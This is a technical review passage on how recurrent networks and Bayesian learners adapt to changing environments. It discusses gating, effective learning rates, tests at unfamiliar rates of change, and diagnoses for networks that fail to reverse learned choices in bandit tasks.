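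Foucault and Meyniel trained versions of the network that each lacked one feature, to find out which features mattered. Without gating, a unit had no $z$ or $r$ to adjust. Without lateral connections, each unit filtered the observations independently of the others. Without recurrent training, training changed only the output weights, and the weights that control memory kept their random starting values. They also tried a harder task, in which the probability of a 1 after a 1 and the probability of a 0 after a 0 were both hidden and jumped independently. The full network scored 98% on it.

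| Missing part | Points lost with one hidden parameter | Points lost with two |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Lateral connections | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| Recurrent training | 11.0 | 29.9 |

Leaving the recurrent connections untrained hurt performance the most in both tasks. Random connections also retain some information about the past, but without training, nothing adjusts how long they retain it to match the pace of change.

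The result for gating is open to dispute. A reviewer objected that the comparison was not fully fair, because the version without gating fixed the gates at values chosen by hand. Tuning a constant $z$ would have given the network a suitable but fixed memory, and so would have shown how much of the benefit came from varying the memory. Foucault and Meyniel mention this option but did not try it. In their reply to the reviewers, they agreed that their study could not prove gating necessary.

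Networks without gates improved slowly as they grew. With 1,000 units they reached 97.6%, and by extrapolation they would need more than 10,000 to match the 11-unit GRU network. In the simpler task, three-unit GRU networks came within about 1% of the best score of larger ones. It seems that networks can form this kind of memory without gates but need far more units to do so.

### Learning faster when less certain

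Foucault and Meyniel measured the effective learning rate at each step, which is the change in the prediction divided by the prediction error. If a network predicts a 1 with probability 0.2, then sees a 1 and raises its prediction to 0.36, its effective learning rate is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2. They averaged it over 10,000 sequences in which the changes came at the same steps. The GRU networks' learning rate peaked after each change, at the same time as the Bayesian predictor's and almost as high. Versions with a part missing had lower and earlier peaks and higher learning rates between changes.

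The Bayesian predictor's learning rate rises even though its assumed hazard rate stays fixed. Suppose that its belief about the hidden probability has mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. After it observes a 1, Bayes' rule raises the mean by $V/\mu$. The prediction error was $1-\mu$, so the effective learning rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

and the same formula holds after a 0. (The possibility of a change before the next observation also pulls the prediction slightly towards 0.5.) For a given prediction, the learning rate thus depends only on how uncertain the belief is. It is 1/3 when all values of the hidden probability seem equally likely, and 0.04 when the predictor believes the value is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Surprising outcomes after a change make the belief more uncertain and so raise the learning rate, which falls again as evidence about the new value accumulates.

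As with the two levers, the assumed hazard rate limits how certain the belief can become. When the prediction is 0.5, allowing for an unseen jump is enough to keep the learning rate above $h/3$, and noise in the outcomes keeps it higher still. A predictor with a higher assumed hazard rate therefore stays less certain and learns faster, even during long stable periods.

Foucault and Meyniel also tested whether trained networks keep track of their uncertainty. They defined precision as minus the logarithm of the belief's standard deviation, so higher precision means less uncertainty. They then looked for a weighted sum of the 11 activities that matched the Bayesian predictor's precision. On new sequences, the typical correlation between the two was 0.82, although training had rewarded the networks only for good predictions. When the decoded precision was low, the next effective learning rate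 tended to be high, with a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.88 for the Bayesian predictor.

Such correlations can mislead. Precision tends to be higher when predictions are close to 0 or 1, so a network that represents only the prediction might seem to represent precision too. This was largely the case in networks without gating. The mutual information between prediction and decoded precision, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 5.2 in those networks, 0.7 in the full GRU networks and 0.6 in the Bayesian predictor. The full GRU networks could make the same prediction with different degrees of certainty.

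Foucault and Meyniel then changed the decoded precision directly. At 1,000 randomly chosen moments, they added a small pattern to the network's activity that raised or lowered the decoded precision by a set amount. They built the patterns to have a constant overall size and to leave the current prediction unchanged. Lowering the precision raised the learning rate at the next step, and raising it lowered the learning rate, roughly in proportion. This effect disappeared in networks missing any of the three parts. These results support the idea that the GRU networks used their internal precision to set how fast they learned, and they are much stronger evidence for it than the correlations.

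Precision measures certainty about the hidden parameter's current value, not how often that value changes. In the main experiments, every training sequence had the same 1 in 75 chance of change at each step, so a network had nothing to gain by estimating the rate separately. The rate could remain implicit in the weights that determine how fast precision grows in calm periods and how far it falls after a surprise.

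### Reacting to changes and learning how often they come

A learner that has no information about how often the world changes can still learn faster when changes are more frequent. For example, a learner might detect each change as it happens, discard its old data, and start again with all values of the hidden probability equally likely. After $n$ observations since the last change, its learning rate is $1/(n+3)$. Its average learning rate is 0.16 if changes come every 10 steps and 0.037 if they come every 100. The learner follows the same rule in both cases, but when changes are more frequent, it spends more of its time just after a change, when its learning rate is high.

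Reacting to a single change is therefore a different ability from adjusting to how often changes happen. An agent that adjusts to the frequency of changes responds differently to the same recent outcomes depending on how often the world changed earlier. A good test would show an agent identical recent outcomes after a history of either rare or frequent changes. A difference in average learning rates is not enough to show that an agent has this ability.

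Training can adjust a network to the frequency of changes. When Foucault and Meyniel trained networks at different change-point probabilities, those from more changeable environments updated their predictions more overall during testing, as the Bayesian predictor does. Foucault and Meyniel conclude that a network's activity allows it to adapt quickly to a given change, while training tunes the speed of this adaptation to how often changes occur. If so, a network trained at one rate keeps the speed that suited that rate after its weights freeze. (One that never met a change in training may not have learned to react at all.)

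Foucault and Meyniel also report that a trained network can still perform well at change-point probabilities other than the one used in training. The network could do this without recognizing the new rate of change, because reacting to individual changes helps whatever the rate, and even a constant learning rate scored about 90% in the main test. What counts as performing well is also open to interpretation. Foucault and Meyniel say that networks trained with two hidden parameters still perform well on sequences with one, but a reviewer of the paper's first version judged that these networks did quite poorly.

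Networks can also learn whether two parameters tend to change together. Foucault and Meyniel trained some networks on sequences of 0s and 1s in which two hidden parameters, one governing what follows a 0 and the other what follows a 1, always jumped at the same time. They trained other networks on sequences where the parameters jumped independently. In one test, a long run of 1s followed a stretch in which a 1 rarely came after another 1. The run suggested that the probability of a 1 after a 1 had jumped. It contained no evidence about what follows a 0, but if the parameters change together, the one for 0s had probably jumped too. Networks trained on joint changes revised their prediction for what follows a 0 significantly more than networks trained on independent changes. Versions without gating, lateral connections or recurrent training did not show this difference.

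The two groups of full networks had nearly the same prediction scores in each environment, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in what they had learned about change.

### One network trained on two rates

The restless-bandit network of Wang and colleagues had to handle episodes with slow or fast changes using a single set of frozen weights. The payout probabilities of the two levers always added up to one and changed in jumps. The network's activity was reset before each episode.

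The network lost less reward than the best rule with a constant learning rate, whose rate was 0.5 for this mixture of episodes. It also did better than Thompson sampling that assumed the same volatility in every episode, and the upper confidence bound algorithm, which favors levers tried less often.

Wang and colleagues then examined how quickly the network learned. They grouped episodes into blocks of ten, all slow or all fast, and fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices. The rule described the choices better when each block could have its own learning rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and the fitted rates were higher in the fast blocks. As a check, they applied the same analysis to choices generated by the rule with a constant learning rate. The analysis recovered the constant rate, so the fitting method alone did not create the difference.

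That check does not distinguish between reacting to individual changes and adjusting to how often they occur. A learner that assumed the same intermediate hazard rate in every episode could also have a higher fitted learning rate in fast episodes, because it would be uncertain more often. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as the network adjusting its learning rate to each episode's volatility. This is plausible, since doing so would have earned more reward in training, but their analysis does not rule out a fixed hazard rate.

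The network had trained on both kinds of episode, so at most it had to work out which of the two rates applied. The experiment did not include a third rate, so it provides no evidence about how the network would handle a slower, faster or intermediate rate.

### What the activity does during reversals

In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025) examined activity inside 40 recurrent networks as they detected a reversal, and compared it with recordings from two monkeys. One option was rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped once per block of trials. For the networks, the swap came at random on one of the ten middle trials. Kim and colleagues trained the networks to copy choices based on a Bayesian model of how monkeys behave in this task, which is to keep to one option and then switch abruptly a few trials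 after the reversal.

The units in these networks had a time scale of 20 milliseconds, while a trial lasted 500 milliseconds, so any memory that spanned several trials had to come from the trained connections. Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracked the probability that a reversal had occurred. This activity increased on the trial after a missed reward and decreased after a reward, and adding up these shifts predicted its level well from trial to trial. The monkeys' prefrontal cortex had a similar pattern. Altering this activity in the networks biased the networks' choices.

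At the start of each trial, the activity behaved as if it lay on a line attractor, a continuous line of activity patterns that each persist until new input arrives. The position along this line can store the total evidence so far. While the network or monkey chose and received its outcome, the activity moved away from the line, but different levels of evidence remained distinguishable.

A perfect line attractor holds evidence without decay, like the lever belief with $h = 0$, but a belief suited to repeated reversals has to decay. Each block contained exactly one reversal, so the experiment tests reactions to a change rather than adjustment to how often changes occur. On the trial after the switch, the reversal signal fell whether or not the switch had earned a reward. That would make sense in a task with no second reversal, but it could hurt performance where reversals are frequent.

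Networks that perform the same task equally well may also store evidence differently. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) examines a task in which a cue indicates which of two noisy signals to add up. Networks trained on this task usually store the total along lines of fixed points, which are activity patterns that stay the same until new input arrives. One network in the paper had only unstable fixed points, and it solved the task without keeping its activity near them or directly using them to remember the total. The task involved no reversals, but networks trained on reversals could differ in the same way. If two of them scored equally at the training rate, one might still fail sooner when it has to hold evidence for longer than in training.

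## Trained agents tested on slower and faster change

If two networks do equally well at the training rate, only tests at other rates can show which one handles change better. The scores from these tests are easy to misread because fast change is harder even for an agent with the correct assumption about the rate. A drop in reward therefore combines the effects of a harder task and a wrong assumption.

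Researchers can separate the two by training one agent at each of several rates of change, freezing the weights, and testing every agent at every rate. They compare each score in the resulting grid with the best achievable at that test rate. For agents with a constant learning rate, the earlier formula for tracking error gives every value in the grid exactly. The table uses a noise variance of 1 and shows each agent's error as a multiple of the smallest possible error at the test rate.

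| Drift variance in training | Test at 0.01 | Test at 0.1 | Test at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.44 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 4.37 | 1.52 | 1.00 |

Raw errors would give a different impression, because they also depend on how hard each world is. The middle agent's raw error is 0.18 in the slow world, 0.37 in the middle world it trained in, and 2.30 in the fast world. Its error is lowest in the slow world, but is still 69% above the minimum there. The slow agent's raw error is 53 times larger in the fast world than in the slow one. The harder task accounts for a factor of 15, and the wrong learning rate for the remaining factor of 3.4.

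The middle agent also has the best average across the three tests, 1.37 against 2.02 and 2.30, although its learning rate never changes. A network can therefore do fairly well at many rates of change without adjusting to any of them. Beating the middle row in both outer columns would be evidence that a network does adjust.

Tests also need rates that are far enough apart. When noise is heavy, the best learning rates are small and the error is close to $(ar + q/a)/2$. An agent tuned to $k$ times the true drift variance then has an error of

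$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{k} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

times the minimum. That is 1.06 for a twofold mismatch and 1.74 for a tenfold one. A test at twice the training variance would hardly reveal a problem, even in an agent that cannot adjust at all.

### Restless bandits at several volatilities

Tuzsus, Pappas and Peters describe an experiment much like this grid in a 2024 preprint, *A meta reinforcement learning account of behavioral adaptation to volatility in recurrent neural networks*. They trained some networks at low volatility, some at medium volatility and some at varying levels. Networks trained at medium or varying volatility adapted better to different test volatilities than networks trained only at low volatility, according to a summary in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues,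 2025). Tuzsus adds in a 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne, *Reinforcement Learning in dynamic environments*, that networks trained on varying volatility adjusted both their learning rates and their exploration.

Neither account reports whether training on varying volatility beat training on medium volatility alone. That comparison matters most because a network tuned to a single, moderate level of volatility could also beat one trained only at low volatility.

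The reported change in learning rates is better evidence of adjustment, at least if the payoffs drifted, as they did in the group's other bandit studies. A Kalman filter with a fixed assumed drift that tracks a single option settles at the same learning rate whatever the true drift. If the payoffs jumped instead, a learner that assumes a fixed hazard rate would still learn faster on average when changes were frequent. Even with drift, a filter's uncertainty about a bandit option grows while the agent doesn't choose it, so an agent that switches more often in a volatile environment will have a higher average learning rate even if its assumed drift is the same. A convincing analysis would compare learning rates for options that had gone unchosen for the same length of time.

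Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) describe a closely related setup in more detail in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, where networks chose among four options with drifting payoffs. They compared 24 designs, which differed in the type of memory unit, the training loss, the encouragement of random choices during training, and whether random noise disturbed the network's computations. The best design used noisy LSTM units, another kind of gated unit, and performed about as well as people. Noise may also help networks handle change they didn't see in training. Tuzsus and colleagues cite earlier work in which noisy networks trained on fixed payoffs could handle changing ones, while noise-free networks could not.

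The networks and the people reached similar scores in different ways. People favored options whose payoffs they were unsure about, which is called directed exploration. The networks did not, and they had a stronger tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome. This difference could matter when payoffs change at a new rate. An agent that uses directed exploration returns to a neglected option once it is uncertain enough about the payoff, which happens sooner if the agent assumes that payoffs drift faster. The tendency to repeat choices does not depend on the assumed rate in this way.

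Flimm and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 576 units and found clear directed exploration only in the largest. They measured performance by cumulative regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Average regret over 300 trials was 1,394 for the smallest networks, 1,209 for the largest and 1,390 for people, but the evidence for these differences was inconclusive. Even the largest networks switched options on only 13% of trials, compared with 29% for people.

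All these networks were also tested at an unfamiliar rate of change, with a drift variance of 2.8 instead of the 10 used in training. Flimm and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from the 2024 preprint's results that the networks could probably adapt. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the preprint's networks had trained at other settings and the new ones had trained at only one drift variance.

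The mismatch is also small, which is a better reason not to worry. With $k = 3.6$, the formula for heavy noise gives an extra tracking error of no more than 21%, and the extra error is smaller when noise is lower. This applies to an option that the agent observes on every trial, so the loss of reward in a four-option task could differ. Training a second group at 2.8 would settle the question.

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rate of change. Two of the 576-unit networks had regrets above 8,000 after training, and Flimm and colleagues trained them again. If a grid has only one network per training rate, a reader could mistake such a failure for an inability to cope with a new rate.

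### Switching points in unfamiliar places

It is easier to find the best achievable score in prediction than in bandits, because the predictor's choices don't affect what it sees. Genewein and colleagues used sequences of 256 zeros and ones, divided into segments. Within a segment, the hidden probability of a 1 stayed fixed, and at each switching point a new probability replaced it. The networks saw only the digits. Four rules for placing the switching points produced very different amounts of change:

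| Rule | Placement of switching points | Average number in 256 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Every segment has the same length, here 20 | 12 |
| Random uniform | Each segment's length is a random number from 1 to 256 | 1.7 |
| PTW | A coin flip decides whether to split the sequence in half, then whether to split each half, and so on | 4 |
| LIN | At step $k$ of a segment, a switch follows with probability $1/(2k)$ | 17 |

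PTW (Partition Tree Weighting) and LIN are also the names of exact Bayesian predictors that assume the corresponding rules, so each gets the best possible average score on sequences that follow its rule.

The rules differ in more than their average switch rate. Under LIN, the chance of a switch falls from 50% at the first step of a segment to 1% at the fiftieth. Under PTW, half of all sequences have no switch, and about one in five has eight or more. Training on PTW sequences therefore exposes a network to a wide range of switch rates.

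Genewein and colleagues tested five architectures: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM network, a version of each with an added memory stack, and a transformer. They trained each from ten random starting points. They scored each network by its extra log loss compared with a predictor that knew both the switching points and the hidden probabilities.

The best run of every architecture came close to the exact predictor on the kind of sequence used in training, except that the plain recurrent network did slightly worse on PTW. On regular sequences, the networks learned the timing of switches well enough to match a predictor that was told about each switch when it happened. These networks would presumably keep predicting switches at the old intervals if the intervals changed.

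The unfamiliar test used random uniform sequences, which have fewer switches on average than PTW or LIN sequences. Networks of every architecture trained on LIN performed about as well as the exact LIN predictor. That predictor loses accuracy here because it wrongly assumes the sequences come from LIN, not because it makes errors in calculation. The match suggests that the networks lost accuracy for the same reason.

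Networks trained on PTW did slightly better on the new sequences than the exact PTW predictor. The networks that had come closest to the predictor on familiar sequences tended to have the smallest advantage over it. Networks that had learned the PTW rule less precisely also seem to have followed it less closely when it no longer applied. The advantage was too small to be much of a reason to train networks less thoroughly.

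Comparing networks with exact predictors improves on the basic grid because it separates two sources of loss. The first is the training assumption, and its effect is the gap between the best score at the test rate and the score of an ideal agent that keeps that assumption. Any further loss comes from the network's own errors. The two need to be measured separately because a network can also make up part of the first gap, as those trained on PTW did.

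The networks in these tests only predicted zeros and ones, so the results do not show whether networks check abandoned options often enough when the environment changes faster than in training.

### Longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on PTW sequences of 256 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. The longer sequences also switch less often on average. A PTW sequence of $n$ steps has on average $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ switches, which gives four in 256 steps and six in 4,096. The average rate therefore falls from one switch in 64 steps to one in 683, a more than tenfold slowdown.

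All the networks fell further behind the exact predictor as the sequences grew longer. The two LSTM versions degraded least. Genewein and colleagues judge that performance remained reasonably good and that the recurrent networks' internal dynamics didn't break down catastrophically.

Individual sequences suggest two different causes of error. In one sequence of 512 steps with no switch, the LSTM network's loss was highest around step 128, where a switch was most likely in training, and around step 384. Its predictions stayed stable in between. One would expect this pattern if the network's computation still worked but relied on the switch timing from training. The transformer's predictions on the same sequence got worse from step 256 onward, where the training sequences had ended. That looks more like a failure to handle sequences longer than those in training.

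The same wrong assumption could help or hurt, depending on the sequence. In PTW sequences of 512 steps, the likeliest switching point is step 256. When a switch occurred there, the networks gave it a lower probability than the exact predictor did. When the sequence contained no switches, every network except the transformer predicted better than the exact predictor around that step, because the exact predictor had allowed for a switch. A few sequences without switches could therefore make a trained network look better than optimal.

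Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on 32-step sequences, in which PTW produces a switch about every 13 steps, and tested them at other lengths. They compared these networks with others trained separately at each test length. The 32-step networks' disadvantage relative to the exact predictor was smallest near 32 steps and grew at both shorter and longer lengths. Shorter PTW sequences change faster on average and longer ones more slowly, so the networks did worse when change was either faster or slower than in training. But length and rate varied together, so the test can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep the length fixed and vary only the hazard rate.

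### Training on a range of rates

An obvious remedy is to vary the rate of change between training episodes. In theory, this adds little loss at any single rate. The mixture bound from earlier implies that an ideal predictor trained on three equally common rates loses at most 1.1 nats per episode compared with a specialist. For a rate that appears in only 1% of training episodes, the loss is at most 4.6 nats. Real networks may do worse on rare rates because those episodes contribute little to training.

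An agent that has to infer the hazard rate falls behind a specialist mostly early in an episode, before it has enough evidence about the rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.01 or 0.1, with equal odds, and the agent can see reversals as they happen. If the true rate is 0.1, evidence for it accumulates at 0.144 nats per step on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 21 steps. If the true rate is 0.01, reaching the same odds takes about 42 steps. It takes longer if the agent has to infer reversals from noisy payouts. An agent whose memory resets every 50 trials may therefore spend much of each episode unsure of the rate, which gives the specialist an advantage. Averaged over thousands of trials without a reset, that advantage is almost zero per trial. Reports on such agents should show early and late performance separately.

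Suppose an agent is trained on drift variances from 0.01 to 1, with a noise variance of 1, and can use only the learning rates suited to that range. If the drift variance is 100, the agent uses its highest learning rate, 0.618, and its error is only 16% above the minimum. If the drift variance is 0.0001, it uses its lowest learning rate, 0.095, and its error is five times the minimum.

The difference arises because the best learning rate cannot exceed 1. In a fast enough world, even an ideal agent does little more than copy the latest outcome, but as worlds get slower, the best learning rate keeps falling towards zero. However, the error in the slow world is small in absolute terms, at 0.05 against a minimum of 0.01, and might barely affect which option the agent chooses. Whether to extend the training range to slower worlds depends on how much precision the task needs.

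A real network might not use the nearest learning rate it learned in training. Its computation could fail instead, although the networks in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction* still performed well at some unfamiliar rates.

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning developed broader methods for unfamiliar tasks in the early 2020s. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ajay, Gupta and colleagues proposed training several policies, each robust to a different degree of change in the mix of tasks, and choosing among them at test time. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues instead sampled difficult tasks more often during training so that the agent would do better on its worst cases.

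The second idea needs a careful definition of "difficult" when it is applied to rates of change. Even ideal agents score lower in fast worlds, so a method that picks difficult tasks by raw score will train mostly on fast change. In the grid above, the constant learning rate with the smallest worst-case raw error is 0.618, which suits the fast world but makes the slow-world error more than four times the minimum. A learning rate of 0.24 instead minimizes the largest error relative to the best achievable, keeping the error within 54% of the minimum in all three worlds. Robust training should therefore correct for difficulty as in the grid, though this requires an estimate of the best score at every rate of change used in training.

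### What transformers can do in theory

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) prove in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that, under certain conditions, transformers can handle change without knowing in advance how much there will be. Their transformer learns to copy an expert algorithm's choices from recorded histories, and its weights then stay fixed. The proof uses a network that keeps several candidate policies in its activations, samples among them, and discards outdated information through a strategy similar to restarting.

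The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, the difference between the agent's total reward and what it would have earned by always taking the best action at that moment. Let $T$ be the number of steps and let $J$ be one more than the number of changes. If the network copies the expert well enough, its dynamic regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{JT}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A second bound, based on the total size of the changes instead of their number, applies when it is lower. Chen and colleagues note that these match the best possible worst-case rates for non-stationary bandits. By contrast, LinUCB, a standard algorithm for unchanging bandits, can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

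At a constant hazard rate $h$, the number of changes is about $hT$, so the bound becomes roughly $T\sqrt{h}$. The bound on loss per step is then proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, making it about three times larger at $h = 0.1$ than at $h = 0.01$.

The conditions for good copying are demanding. With 1,000 steps and $J = 10$, the theorem requires at least about 100 million recorded histories before errors from limited training data fall below the main term, ignoring constants and logarithms. It allows one of the network's layers to be about a trillion units wide. These conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, transformers matched or outperformed expert algorithms. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists and can learn from examples, but it gives little indication of how large a practical network must be.

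The bound also has no term for the difference between rates of change in training and at test. A transformer could copy an expert almost perfectly on histories with rare changes and still copy it badly when changes are frequent. The network may not learn the expert's ability to handle unknown rates, especially if the training histories contain few examples of the expert reacting to rapid change.

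Run and Ding argue that average return is not enough to show adaptation in such systems. They recommend varying how often changes occur and how visible they are, and measuring recovery after each change and sensitivity to outdated history. They also find that the field has no shared standard for reporting these results. Recovery curves would help interpret a grid, because two agents can have the same average score even if one reacts too slowly to reversals and the other abandons good options during stable periods.

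Their recommendations cover language-model agents whose later decisions depend on the results of their earlier actions. Such agents may retrieve records from much earlier. In a world that alternates between a few conditions, an old record can mislead an agent after a change and become useful again when the earlier condition returns. An agent trained where old conditions never come back might learn to discard those records, and would then have to relearn each condition every time it returned. The faster the conditions alternated, the more often it would have to relearn them. Varying only the hazard rate would miss this problem, so a fair test should also vary how often old conditions return.

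## Why some networks fail to reverse what they learned

A trained network may keep pulling lever A long after lever B has become the better one. This can have at least four causes, and the network's score doesn't show which are responsible.

A network that keeps choosing option A after option B has become the better choice may be responding correctly given its training. If changes were rare or absent in training, it should need a lot of evidence before it abandons A. Alternatively, its activity may have settled into a stable state that contrary evidence cannot shift. It may also have stopped trying B, so it receives no evidence that B has improved. Finally, its activity may have moved outside the range it covered in training, where training did not shape its responses.

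The remedy depends on the cause. For example, training on more varied rates of change can correct a wrong assumption about how fast the environment changes, but extra exploration does little for a network that already receives evidence of a change and doesn't respond to it.

### A test for each cause

As in the prediction tests, an experimenter can check whether the network's inference is sound by comparing it with a Bayesian learner that assumes conditions are the same as in training. In a bandit task, the two won't see the same history if each makes its own choices. To avoid this, Mikulik and colleagues let the trained network play, then fed its actions and rewards to the Bayesian agent. If the two would change levers at about the same point after a reversal, the network is correctly applying an assumption that no longer holds.

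Mikulik and colleagues found that their networks behaved much like Bayesian agents on 14 tasks whose hidden parameters stayed fixed during each 20-step episode. The networks' memories differed from the Bayesian agents', though. A Bayesian agent that assumes a fixed coin treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same evidence, while a network may end up in a different state after each. This could matter after a reversal, such as ten wins followed by ten misses. The Bayesian agent would treat that sequence like ten of each in any other order, but a network that retains some of the order might respond differently.

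The comparison therefore has to include reversals. Mikulik and colleagues compared their agents only on histories from the training tasks, and they say the main obstacle to applying their method more widely is that it is hard to cover enough possible histories.

A single unit with strong feedback shows how a network can get stuck. Let its activity be $u$, and let $c$ be an input that pushes against its current state. At each step the unit updates to

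$$u' = \tanh(2u - c)$$

Without input, the unit's activity stays near 0.96 or −0.96. Starting from 0.96, a steady contrary input of 0.6 turns it negative in 12 steps, but an input of 0.5 never does, because the unit's feedback offsets it at every step. A learner that adds up evidence would eventually reverse under either input. Researchers can therefore test whether a network is stuck by repeatedly feeding it the same contrary outcome, such as "pulled A, no reward". The network is stuck if it still chooses A after far more misses than any reasonable learner that counts evidence would need to switch.

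*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) applies a similar test to trained agents by holding the action and reward inputs fixed. Each action-reward pair has its own attractor, here a repeating cycle of activity, which can correspond to a different action from the one held fixed. A missed reward changes which states are stable in such a network, so the network does not stay stuck on its old choice.

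An agent that has stopped trying B needs a different test. The experimenter can force it to pull B several times and then let it choose freely. If it now prefers B, its inference was working and it only lacked evidence. Results from Tuzsus and colleagues give reason to expect this lack of evidence in tasks with several independent options. Their best networks lacked directed exploration and switched options on only 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for people. However, if the agent rarely made such choices in training, forcing them may put its activity in unfamiliar states.

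A network's activity can also leave the range seen in training because an episode lasts too long. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied language models that summarize earlier text in a recurrent state. Some of these models predicted text well up to their training length and much worse beyond it. In one model trained on 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the spread of values in the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that models fail on long sequences because they reach states they never explored in training.

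Comparing each model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the recent part showed that models that failed on long texts depended heavily on the first tokens. The remedy was to train them briefly with starting states taken from the ends of other sequences. After 500 extra steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000.

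Longer episodes don't always cause trouble, since networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps still behaved well when run for 30. But a network's activity may keep changing even when the task stays the same. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, De Vries, He and colleagues (2025) estimated how sure standard recurrent agents were about which task they faced in a five-lever bandit and a small gridworld. As evidence accumulates in a fixed task, an ideal belief narrows and settles. The agents' estimated beliefs narrowed but shifted by a larger amount at each step. This finding depends on the estimation method, as other versions showed almost no trend in confidence.

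Resetting the network's activity can help in all four cases, so it is a poor way to distinguish them. A reset can clear a mistaken belief, free a stuck network, return unfamiliar activity to its starting point, and perhaps even lead the agent to try both levers again. A better test for unfamiliar activity is to run a long episode in which nothing changes. A network that makes sound inferences from the assumption that change is rare should do well there. If the network gets worse and a reset restores its performance, the length of the episode probably caused the decline.

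| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound inference from the training rate | Give the same history to a Bayesian learner with the training assumption | Both change levers at about the same point |
| Activity stuck in a stable state | Repeat a contrary outcome many times | The network never switches |
| No evidence of the change | Force several pulls of the neglected lever | Free choices move to that lever |
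| Activity outside its training range | Run a long episode without changes, then reset the activity | Performance falls and then recovers |

### Networks trained where nothing changes

In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) tested networks on reversals that were not in their training. Each network had 48 tanh units and received its last action and reward as input. It trained on 50,000 games of 100 trials each. In each game, one of two levers, chosen at random at the start, paid off 95% of the time and the other 5%, and these odds stayed fixed throughout the game.

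Some networks were exact, meaning they computed without noise. In others, each unit added a random number to its summed input at every step before applying the tanh function. This internal noise differs from noise in the agent's observations and from randomness in its final choice. *Noise in Cognition* makes the same distinction for people and notes that noise within the computation can build up as evidence arrives.

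Findling and Wyart trained 50 networks in each condition and then froze their weights. Exact and noisy networks both performed optimally on the training task. In the test games, the levers swapped payoffs halfway through 50 trials. Networks with moderate noise (a standard deviation of about 0.5) soon changed levers, while exact networks mostly kept to their original choice.

The exact networks' activity did reflect the misses. After the reversal, the part that represented the previous reward changed sign, as it did in the noisy networks, but the part that represented the next action did not change with it. Lack of evidence cannot explain this either. The levers' reward probabilities mirrored each other, so pulling the old lever and missing 95% of the time was as informative as trying the new one.

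A harder test used games of 100 trials with a reversal every 25 trials and payoffs of 80% and 20%. A comparison condition used the same payoffs without reversals. Noisy networks earned much more than exact ones when the levers reversed. Findling and Wyart also fitted a simple learning rule to the networks' choices and found that the noisy networks had a higher learning rate with reversals than without. The exact networks' learning rate did not differ between the two conditions.

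Findling and Wyart removed the internal noise from trained networks. In networks trained on fixed payoffs, this slowed the response to a reversal, so the noise was still helping after training. Then they trained new networks on games that included reversals. Exact and noisy networks now did about equally well, and both learned faster when there were reversals. Removing the noise from the noisy networks improved their performance.

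Other ways of making training less rigid worked less well than internal noise, which beat all of them in the games with repeated reversals. Rewarding the networks for choosing more randomly did not help. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did help, and in the reversal task it worked best when it switched off half the units. Networks trained with dropout did even better when all units were active during testing, so the benefit came from the weights that dropout had produced.

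A second task gave similar results. In training, networks saw one symbol five times in a row and had to choose the action it predicted. At test, they saw sequences of different symbols and had to combine what each implied. Exact networks relied on the first symbol alone, which had worked in training because the later symbols always repeated it. Noisy networks used the whole sequence and chose correctly 87% of the time, close to the 92% of an ideal observer.

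### Were the exact networks wrong?

An ideal learner with the same training would also have failed the single-reversal test. Suppose that it is certain the payoffs never change. Every outcome multiplies or divides the odds in favor of A by 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the log-odds are

$$L = (n_A - n_B)\,\ln 19$$

where $n_A$ counts the outcomes that favor A (wins on A and misses on B) and $n_B$ counts those that favor B. The learner chooses whichever lever is ahead in this count. To change its mind, it needs about as many contrary outcomes as its earlier lead.

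If A is better for the first 25 trials, its lead averages 22.5. After the reversal, the lead shrinks by an average of 0.9 per trial, so it takes about 25 trials to disappear, which is the rest of the game. The ideal learner would choose the lever that is now better on only about 4% of trials in the second half. Even on the last trial, it has only a 37% chance of choosing that lever.

A learner that expected a reversal once in 50 trials would switch after just two misses in a row. The exact networks behave differently only because their training supported the assumption that payoffs never change. Their failure to reverse is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a faulty computation.

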